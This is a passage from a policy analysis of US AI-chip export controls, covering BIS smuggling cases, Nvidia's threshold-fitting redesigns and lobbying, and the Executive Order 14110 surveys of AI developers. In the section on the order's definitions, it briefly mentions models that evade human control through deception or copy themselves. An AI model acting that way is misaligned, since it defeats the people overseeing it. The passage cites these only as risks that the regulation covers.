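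The government's strongest evidence against this account is that it has charged 17 defendants. But the Justice Department brings the charges, and they could have come from cases that frustrated Commerce investigators took to the FBI. A better test would be how many chip investigations BIS opened, closed and referred each year, and why it closed them. The departments' joint statement did not include those figures.

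The allegations fit what former employees say about the department in general. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), some describe "chaos" and "micromanaging", and allege failures to act on evidence of smuggling. People familiar with licensing have similarly complained of decisions waiting for Kessler and Lutnick. But the sources in both sets of reports are mostly anonymous, and former employees may have grievances or may have seen only part of a case. BIS was also losing experienced staff that year, which could have contributed to the slowdown.

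Lutnick has yet to answer questions about this under oath. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December* that he is due to give the Senate Banking Committee a sworn, transcribed interview on December 17, 2026, in place of a public hearing planned for December 10. The interview will be private, and the committee has not said whether it will publish the transcript. House Democrats are also still examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, affected his decisions on chip exports.

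### Knowing where the chips are

More than a year after agents visited Megaspeed, the government has not said publicly how many chips they expected to find there or how many they found. It may be withholding the numbers to protect the criminal case. But the sequence of events suggests that BIS started without an independent count. It opened the inquiry in 2024 and had to ask Nvidia in May 2025 what Megaspeed had bought, directly or through others.

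With good sales records, an inspector would not have to examine every chip. Suppose an operator claims to have 10,000 chips but has sold 500 of them, or 5 percent. The inspector picks 50 serial numbers at random from the seller's records and asks to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

So checking 50 chips in one visit would expose the fraud about nine times in ten. The operator could defeat the check by relabeling other chips or displaying dummies, but the inspector could counter this by running the chips. Nvidia's recent data-center chips contain secret keys that let them prove their identity electronically, so copying a label would not be enough. These inspections would make good use of the officers' time, but someone would still have to travel to each site.

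Chips could also help to verify their location remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance in kilometers = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

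If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can make it seem closer only by extracting the key or having someone near the server answer with the key. Ordinary network delays make the estimate less precise, and regulators would need trusted servers fairly close to the data centers.

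Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025. A smuggler would have no reason to turn it on, though an honest operator could use it to find stolen or misplaced chips. BIS could not easily have required location checks of Megaspeed, but the license requirements of November 2026 let it ask many buyers in Singapore and Malaysia for serial numbers, inspections or location checks before the chips leave the factory.

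## Chipmakers' redesigns, lobbying and knowledge

When BIS publishes a performance limit, a chipmaker can design a chip that stays under it. Nvidia has done this after each of the main limits on its sales to China. The last column below shows how many months passed between the first public news of a chip and BIS's response.

| Limit | Nvidia's chip for China | What Nvidia reduced | BIS's response | Months |
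|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: link speed and performance together | A800, November 2022 | Link speed, from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second | Rule of October 2023 | 11 |
| The same | H800, March 2023 | Link speed, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second | Rule of October 2023 | 7 |
| October 2023: TPP and performance density | H20, November 2023 | Arithmetic speed, to 15 percent of the H100's | License requirement of April 2025 | 17 |
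| April 2025: memory speed of 1,400 gigabytes per second | RTX 6000D, 2025 | Memory speed, to 1,398 gigabytes per second | None announced | |

Nvidia could respond within weeks because it slowed or switched off parts of dies it was already making, rather than designing new ones.

BIS had to agree on each new limit with other departments. Before the October 2023 rule, officials argued for months about where to set the limits, according to The Wire China. One person told the magazine that Commerce, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The Defense, State and Energy Departments and the White House rejected the proposal.

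Raimondo sounded much tougher in public. In December 2023 she warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit so that China could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." News of the H20 had come out the month before, but BIS didn't restrict the chip until 16 months after her speech, under a different president. That was slower than expected at the time, since the trade bulletin *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* cited press reports that BIS would update its limits at least once a year.

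### How closely the H20 fitted the limit

The H20 performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second on a die of 814 square millimeters, the same size as the H100's. Its two scores are:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.91

A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 falls under ECCN 3A090 only if its density is at least 3.2. The H20's TPP was 1.3 percent below 2,400, and its density was 9 percent below 3.2. Nvidia planned two smaller chips at the same time. The L20 had a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, just under the 3.2 cut-off. The L2 had a TPP of 1,544, just under the 1,600 cut-off.

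The density formula made this approach attractive because it counts the whole logic die, including the parts Nvidia has switched off. A large die with much of it disabled therefore gets a low score.

The H20 was a poor chip for training large models, because a developer would need about 6.7 of them to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. But Nvidia kept the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, since BIS had just dropped its link-speed test. It also gave the H20 faster memory, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with the H100's 3,350.

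The faster memory made the H20 good at running finished models. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and for each one the chip has to read the model's weights out of memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights that take up one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. For a single user, the highest possible speeds are:

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

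The H20 is therefore faster at this task, despite having 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic capacity. Its advantage shrinks when it serves many people at once, because a chip can read the weights once and use them for everyone. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so generating 57 tokens per second takes 8 trillion operations per second. The H20 can do 296 trillion per second at 8 bits, enough for about 37 users. With more users than that, its processor becomes the bottleneck and the H100 soon overtakes it. Memory speed matters more again in long conversations, since the chip must also keep rereading what each user has already written.

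BIS knew well before April 2025 that memory mattered. In December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but only when the memory was sold separately, so the same memory could still go to China inside an H20.

### Redesign and smuggling

Nvidia did not break the rules by selling the A800, H800 or H20 while they were below the limits. A company evades export controls when it ships a controlled item without the required license, or lies about the item, the buyer or the destination. The H20 was not a controlled AI chip, and Nvidia advertised the chip's specifications. BIS responded to each redesign by changing the limit and did not accuse the company of a violation.

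CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* describes a smuggling case in which a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the company exported or tried to export more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips. It used falsified shipping papers and received payments from Chinese sources through bank accounts in Southeast Asia. In a New Jersey warehouse connected to the case, an undercover agent watched workers put a fictitious brand's labels on Nvidia chips.

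Prosecutors announced the plea on December 8, 2025, the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, told CyberScoop that the government still has to prosecute violations of the law as it stood at the time, and that chips sold on the black market go to unknown users with no accountability.

A lawful redesign can still defeat the purpose of a control, and may do so on a larger scale than smuggling, because the seller can fill orders openly from its normal production. BIS can't fine a company for legal sales, so it has to choose better limits or leave a wider margin below them.

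BIS had tried to create such a margin in 2023 by requiring sellers to notify it before shipping chips in the weaker band, 3A090.b, to China. But the H20, Nvidia's main data-center product for China, was below that band too. Sellers therefore filed no license applications or notices for it until April 2025, and BIS had to learn about the trade in other ways.

### What chipmakers know before BIS does

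A chipmaker knows what it will sell in two years, how much each customer has ordered, and what stock it holds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs all of this information to set a limit that will last, and mostly has to ask for it. One commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that there is much about commercial supply chains and technology that the government "does not fully understand", and recommended consulting industry before publishing rules.

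Each of BIS's channels has gaps. Companies choose what to present in a private briefing. The technical advisory committees are good at questions such as how to define an operation, but a member who works for a chipmaker has little reason to describe an unannounced product in front of competitors. Public comments arrive after the rule. License files list customers, quantities and intended uses, but only for chips that are already controlled.

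In 2025 the bureau's leadership restricted one of these channels. Soon after taking over, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler urged staff to limit communications with companies and later asked them to enter all meetings in a spreadsheet, according to sources quoted by Marine Link. A record of meetings is a reasonable safeguard for an agency that critics call too close to industry, but BIS had few other ways to learn about products. Meanwhile, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was taking his case directly to the president.

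Companies also have a reason to present what they know selectively. In May 2025, while arguing against export restrictions, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told The Wire China that within an hour of his publishing a report on smuggling, Nvidia asked to meet him, and that it told him the same thing. In December 2026 Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

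In their March 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren had already concluded from the earlier statement that BIS could no longer base licensing decisions on assurances from executives with a financial stake in the outcome. They wanted BIS to verify buyers in person before it reauthorized any licenses for Nvidia's chips bound for China or Southeast Asian intermediaries.

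BIS could have found some warning signs without Nvidia's help. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares two sets of public trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as Taiwanese but is missing from Taiwan's exports to China. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China.

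The same category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, so the analysts also looked at prices. Servers recorded through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI systems. Using wider data, the analysts estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networking. The analysts sell supply-chain data and so benefit from striking results, and some of the expensive servers in the 2026 figures may have contained licensed H200s. Still, a gap of this size would have justified asking Nvidia for its sales records.

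Nvidia is expanding its own capacity to investigate. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*) said the company had created a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone and offered to share information with the government. At the same hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

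### The H20 restriction and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, NPR reported that the Trump administration had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at the president's Mar-a-Lago club. The government told Nvidia that same day that it would need a license to sell the chip to China, according to a securities filing by the company. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. BIS had left both speeds out of its 2023 formula.

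Nvidia had made the H20 for China and could not easily sell it elsewhere, so it took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. AMD's equivalent, the MI308, fell under the same restriction.

Nvidia also began work on a chip to fit the new limit, the RTX 6000D. Reuters reported in August 2025 that its memory speed was 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the threshold of 1,400. Chinese regulators told large companies to stop buying the chip in September, before BIS had announced any response.

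Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration had by then reversed the H20 restriction, after three months, and that on July 14 Nvidia said the government had promised it licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal with Beijing over rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and called the H20 only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, according to The Hill.

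A group of former national security officials and technology policy specialists wrote to Lutnick that the H20 could still speed up Chinese AI, that selling it would leave fewer chips for Americans, and that Beijing would now ask for more concessions. Two senior House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, objected to using export controls as a "bargaining chip". An administration official told The Wire China that even after the reversal the H20 was more tightly controlled than under President Biden, when anyone could sell it to China without a license. Biden's officials replied that they would have restricted it eventually.

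The government began issuing licenses in August, around the time Trump announced that it would take a share of the revenue. Few sales followed, because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 decision

The H200, which Trump cleared in December 2025, was far more powerful than the H20. It has the same processor as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, and its memory is faster than the H20's. Eight Democratic senators called it "vastly more capable than anything China can make".

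The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review in January for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000, so in this case BIS appears to have fitted the limit to existing products. BIS also finally included memory speed in a published threshold, more than two years after the H20 showed why it was needed.

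Deliveries lagged far behind the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May. In July Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China let in a limited number in August under its own import licenses, and most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

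Nvidia then stopped. Colette Kress, who ran the company during Huang's brief absence in November, said that it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25 and had no plans for more. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds a Reuters report that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue:

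$2,400,000,000 ÷ 600,000 = $4,000 per chip

An H200 costs several times as much. $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. Since exports were minimal until mid-July, either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold or the figure for Hong Kong was too high.

The licensing policy remains in force. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia could therefore resume shipments under its existing licenses if it changed its mind and Beijing let the chips in.

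### Two campaigns

Nvidia's lobbyists had little success against the early controls. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the company "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more say if it had argued about where to draw it. The three largest American makers of chipmaking tools, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, took that approach. They cooperated with officials and, according to a person familiar with the talks, persuaded many of them to keep the rules narrow. The companies kept a large business in China, and the person thought the government may have made a mistake in listening to them.

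Nvidia had a stronger case against the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, because the rule restricted sales to most of the world and other companies, including Oracle, objected too. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret". Anthropic, which buys computing power and does not sell chips, wanted the government to keep the rule and tighten parts of it. When Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in false pregnancy bellies and in shipments of live lobsters, Nvidia dismissed the stories as "tall tales". The administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, five days after David Sacks, Trump's AI advisor, publicly called for its removal.

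Nvidia also fought the GAIN AI Act, a proposal by Senator Banks that would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company never held back chips from American customers to serve others. Amazon and Microsoft, both very large buyers of Nvidia's chips, supported the bill. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Huang met Trump and Republican senators in early December, and Congress left the proposal out of the final law.

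Huang's testimony a year later makes that fight look odd, because one of his stated principles was that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He presumably thinks the market already ensures this. BIS's January 2026 rule contains a milder version of the idea in its condition about American supply.

Nvidia's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from about $640,000 in 2024 to several million dollars in 2025, which is still small compared with the $2.4 billion in chips it sold to China in one quarter of 2026. The 2025 figure also omits much of the lobbying that mattered, because employees generally have to register as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time lobbying. A chief executive can therefore speak to the president without registering.

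### The case for selling, and the replies

Chipmakers argue that when they lose sales in China, they lose money for research and their Chinese competitors gain it. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that Biden's controls had "enriched Huawei, without a single benefit in return". Nvidia had a growing business in China to protect. Its revenue there almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent.

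That growth is also the main reply to the argument, because Nvidia earned more in China for two years despite the controls. Factories, packaging plants and memory makers have also struggled to keep up with demand for AI chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). When supply is short, Nvidia can usually find another buyer for a chip it cannot sell in China. The H20 was an exception, because Nvidia had built it for China and was left with the stock.

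The second argument is that controls push China to develop substitutes. Lutnick made a version of it in July 2025, saying the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese chips have since gained much of the home market, which gives the argument some support. But Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and restricted imports of the H200 when Washington was willing to sell both. China's leaders want independence from American chips whether or not they can buy them, so more sales would probably not have kept the country dependent for long.

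Administration officials have disagreed about how quickly China can replace American chips. In June 2025 Commerce told lawmakers that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far too few for its own needs. A month or two later, Sacks criticized Biden's rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. If Commerce's estimate is right, each American chip is more valuable to China, which strengthens the case for restriction.

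Companies also say they need clear thresholds to classify their own chips, but such thresholds let them redesign chips to fall just below the limit. Thea Kendler, who ran BIS's licensing side under Biden, called drawing the line "a fraught process" and said officials had to keep updating it as their information changed. BIS could keep clear thresholds and still reduce the redesign problem by including memory and link speed from the start. It could also require notice of any data-center chip designed mainly for China, which would have covered the H20 in 2023.

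### Capture, delay or a change of policy

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, came close to alleging this in 2023, when a committee review found that BIS too often put the commercial interests of individual companies before national security. Commerce's proposal to permit an equivalent of the A800 fits that criticism, but the evidence for the proposal is one person's account. Commerce also promotes trade, so it could have favored sales without pressure from Nvidia, and BIS later published the stricter rule.

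The delay in restricting the A800 and H800 seems ordinary. BIS chose a poor limit, Nvidia used the gap, and BIS closed it after a year of consultation and argument. The delay over the H20 is harder to excuse. Its specifications were public within weeks of the October 2023 rule, and by December 2024 BIS was restricting the type of memory that made it valuable, so a lack of information does not explain why the chip remained free to export for another four months. Officials may have been busy with the Diffusion Rule, or they may have been content to let China have a weaker chip. No available record of the discussions between departments shows which explanation is correct.

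From July 2025, the main cause was a change in presidential policy. Trump announced the H200 decision himself and left the details to Commerce. Nvidia clearly had influence with him. When Huang stepped down for part of November 2026, after the disclosure of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Trump called him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return, according to Mollman and Feldman.

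Nvidia has not always won. The same administration imposed the H20 restriction, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion, and in November 2026 issued the remote-access rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. Nvidia has since told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, acknowledged that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Most of Nvidia's gains and losses since 2025 have come from decisions made above BIS.

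## The surveys of AI developers under Executive Order 14110

BIS learned little from the chip rules about what American companies were training at home, since domestic sales need no export license. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI. In section 4.2, he directed the Commerce Department to make the developers of the largest models report on their work. The department assigned this to BIS, which already had legal authority to make American companies answer questions.

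### A survey that companies have to answer

That power comes from section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law intended to keep American industry able to supply the armed forces. Section 705 lets the president demand information, reports and sworn testimony to administer the act, and it expressly covers studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. President Obama delegated the study power to the Commerce Department in a 2012 executive order, and the department delegated it to BIS. The Biden administration could therefore question AI developers within three months, without waiting for Congress.

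The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conducts the surveys under *15 CFR Part 702*. It sends each company a letter that explains the survey and sets a deadline. The company must provide the specific facts requested; a total is inadequate if BIS asked for a list. A company can't withhold information because it promised a customer or supplier secrecy. BIS can extend the deadline, generally by no more than two weeks. If a company still doesn't answer, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large AI developer, but its executives would take a court order or a prison term seriously.

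BIS keeps the survey answers confidential. Only the under secretary can release them, and only after finding that secrecy would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. Anyone who willfully discloses them without that finding faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

BIS had mostly used such surveys to study manufacturers. Its *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 request to renew the survey program, mentions studies of rocket propulsion, printed circuit boards, underwater acoustic transducers and the supply chain of the C-17 transport aircraft. More recent surveys covered flu vaccines, drug ingredients and older types of chips. Congress sometimes orders a study, as it did when the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 required the BIS report *U.S. Microelectronics Industrial Base Assessment*.

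A typical survey asks about staff, suppliers, finances and research, with three years of past data and a forecast for the next. BIS usually finishes its report within 12 to 18 months of the request for a study. It expects to survey about 28,000 companies a year and estimates that each will need 11 hours to respond. In its cost calculation, BIS assumes that a quarter of them will not respond, although the law requires them to.

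BIS therefore had plenty of experience collecting business data from companies, but much less judging whether a developer had properly tested a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

### Who had to report, and what

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), placed one duty on companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or demonstrating an intent to develop them. It defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

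These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

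Biden assigned the guidance on red-team testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department. Until NIST produced it, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier for non-state groups to get, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. This rule did not require companies to run such tests.

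Any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "large-scale computing cluster" also had to report its location and computing power, even if it trained no models.

The commerce secretary was supposed to decide which models and clusters counted, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the director of national intelligence, and to update the definitions regularly. In the meantime, the order set these limits:

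- more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model
- more than 10²³ operations if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA
- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, on machines in a single data center connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second.

The first limit is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they average 40 percent of the peak:

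20,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

The company would cross the limit after almost five months. The limit for biological models is a thousand times lower, and 1,000 H100s would reach it in about 70 hours. A low limit makes sense for these models because a specialized model can be dangerous even if it was trained with little compute.

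The cluster limit was less exact because the order counted operations regardless of bit length, whereas TPP, the measure in the chip rules, takes it into account. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a cluster would need about 50,500 H100s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision and about 101,000 at 16-bit. The company with 20,000 would be below the limit either way, so it would have to report its training run but not its cluster.

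### The first survey and the proposed rule

Biden had given the department 90 days. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent its survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. According to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), the companies were committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. BIS could therefore receive two sets of results on the same danger and have no good way to compare them.

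The Defense Production Act kept the answers confidential. BIS's 2025 renewal request lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys it had conducted. On its usual schedule, counted from the day it issued the survey, BIS would have finished the report between January and July 2025, by which time President Trump had revoked the order.

In September 2024, BIS proposed to replace the single survey with permanent reporting. Its proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would have required developers and cluster owners to email BIS every quarter about activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop notifying BIS.

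BIS also changed the limits:

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations to train the model | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Location of a cluster | One data center | No such condition |
| Networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
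| Cluster's peak speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, without sparsity |

Requiring faster networking narrowed the definition, since it would exclude clusters with older, slower connections. Dropping the single-data-center requirement broadened it, because a developer could otherwise have avoided the definition by splitting a huge cluster between two neighboring sites. The phrase "without sparsity" excluded the higher advertised speeds that BIS had already ruled out for chips.

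The change from counting a model's operations to counting a training run's was riskier. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training and another 5 × 10²⁵ for further training by trial and error. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is over the order's limit. Under the proposed rule, the developer could argue that these were two runs, each below the limit. BIS could have replied that its definition of training included both stages, but it did not explain how to add them up.

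This became a practical problem when developers began to build "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to that later training. Ball argues that many earlier thresholds, including the order's, would have missed reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train V3, the basis of its reasoning model R1. Even at the chips' full 8-bit speed, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the order's threshold. As a Chinese company, DeepSeek would not have received the survey, but an American developer could have built a similar model without reporting it.

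Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. BIS and the White House could partly answer this objection by pointing to the duty to keep updating the limits. A company can also calculate how much computing power it will use before it starts training a model, whereas nobody knows in advance exactly what the model will be able to do.

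### Few companies and slow reports

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits. The low end is surprising because BIS had surveyed the main developers eight months earlier. It may have kept the range wide to keep their answers confidential. BIS cited a public count by the research group Epoch AI, rather than its own survey, to show that the limit was above "all or virtually all models in use".

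The number would have grown quickly. A developer using 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, again at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days.

BIS put the reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. If there were 15, each would spend:

5,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 333 hours a year

That is 30 times the average for a BIS survey, but only about two months' work for one employee. The workload was therefore a weak argument against the rule. Companies had more reason to worry about confidentiality, because the government would collect the training plans and security arrangements of every leading American developer in one place. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

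Companies could also object to the breadth of the questions. The order lists three subjects that companies must report on, but BIS wrote that it required reports on four. The subject BIS added was any other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks of concern to national security. This would have let BIS ask about almost anything.

Quarterly reporting would sometimes have been too slow. If the company with 20,000 H100s decided in late April to start its 146-day training run on May 1, it would have just missed the April 15 notice, and BIS would first hear of the run on July 15, day 75. If BIS sent its questions that day and the company took the full 30 days to reply, the answers would arrive on day 105. With 100,000 H100s, the run would take about 29 days and could begin and end between two notices. Most developers plan their largest runs further ahead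 than this, so BIS would usually have had more warning.

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, less than a month before the presidential election. The policy database AGORA still lists the rule as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The survey regulation on BIS's website lacks the section the rule would have added, so the quarterly reporting requirement never took effect.

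### Foreign customers of American clouds

The DPA surveys concerned American developers. Section 4.2 dealt separately with foreigners who train models on rented American computers. For these rules, the administration relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and a 2015 national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad. Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that the new duties for cloud companies were a response to that emergency.

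BIS published the proposal on January 29, 2024, three days after it issued the first survey. A different part of the agency, the new Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, was responsible for the proposal, according to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*. "IaaS" stands for infrastructure as a service, which means renting out computing power and storage. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one used their services to train a large AI model.

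Section 4.2 already specified much of what a reseller would have to record: the customer's name and address, how the customer paid, an email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses and times of the customer's logins. These records would help investigators trace a hacker. They might also have revealed a Chinese developer that had rented chips through a company in a third country, if the reseller checked the customer's identity carefully.

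Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could have used IEEPA not only to collect information but also to prohibit or put conditions on accounts for customers from certain foreign jurisdictions. BIS had no comparable power over the American developers it surveyed.

Because the legal basis was an emergency over cyberattacks, cloud companies' reports on foreign customers covered only models that could help with malicious hacking. Until the secretary chose a better test, the order counted a model as capable of this if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met the 10²⁰ threshold. American developers had to answer the survey if they met either condition. Under these tests, a cloud company would not have had to report a foreign customer that rented 20,000 H100s for five months, but an American developer doing the same work on its own chips would have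 had to report to BIS.

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* ("KYC" stands for "know your customer") was still labeled "proposed" in a copy that AGORA collected in March 2025, two months after President Biden left office. The identity checks also came from an executive order on cloud services that Trump signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term. Trump's revocation of the Biden order removed the instruction to report AI training but did not affect the 2021 order.

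### Whether the Defense Production Act was stretched

Critics of the survey argued that Biden was using a law about military supplies to regulate the safety of commercial software. The act defines national defense as military and energy production, certain aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities. This definition doesn't include the safety of consumer products in general. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, lent the critics' argument some support when he told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". This sounds like product regulation, although a survey can't enforce such a standard.

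BIS replied in the proposed rule that American defense companies will need access to good AI models. Makers of military vehicles, sensors and cybersecurity software already use AI, foundation models could make their products much better, and foreign competitors are adopting these models too. BIS argued that the government should therefore know how many companies are building foundation models, in case it has to encourage more to do so. It should also know how developers test their models, because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and how well they protect them, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces depend on.

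This is a convincing reason to ask about supply, reliability and security. Questions about biological weapons and self-replication need a further argument. BIS argued that the defense industry must prepare for adversaries who use models with these capabilities, and that the government might have to invest in countermeasures. The act's reference to homeland security helps justify the questions about biological weapons. It is harder to connect every way a model might influence "real or virtual events" to the industry's ability to supply the armed forces.

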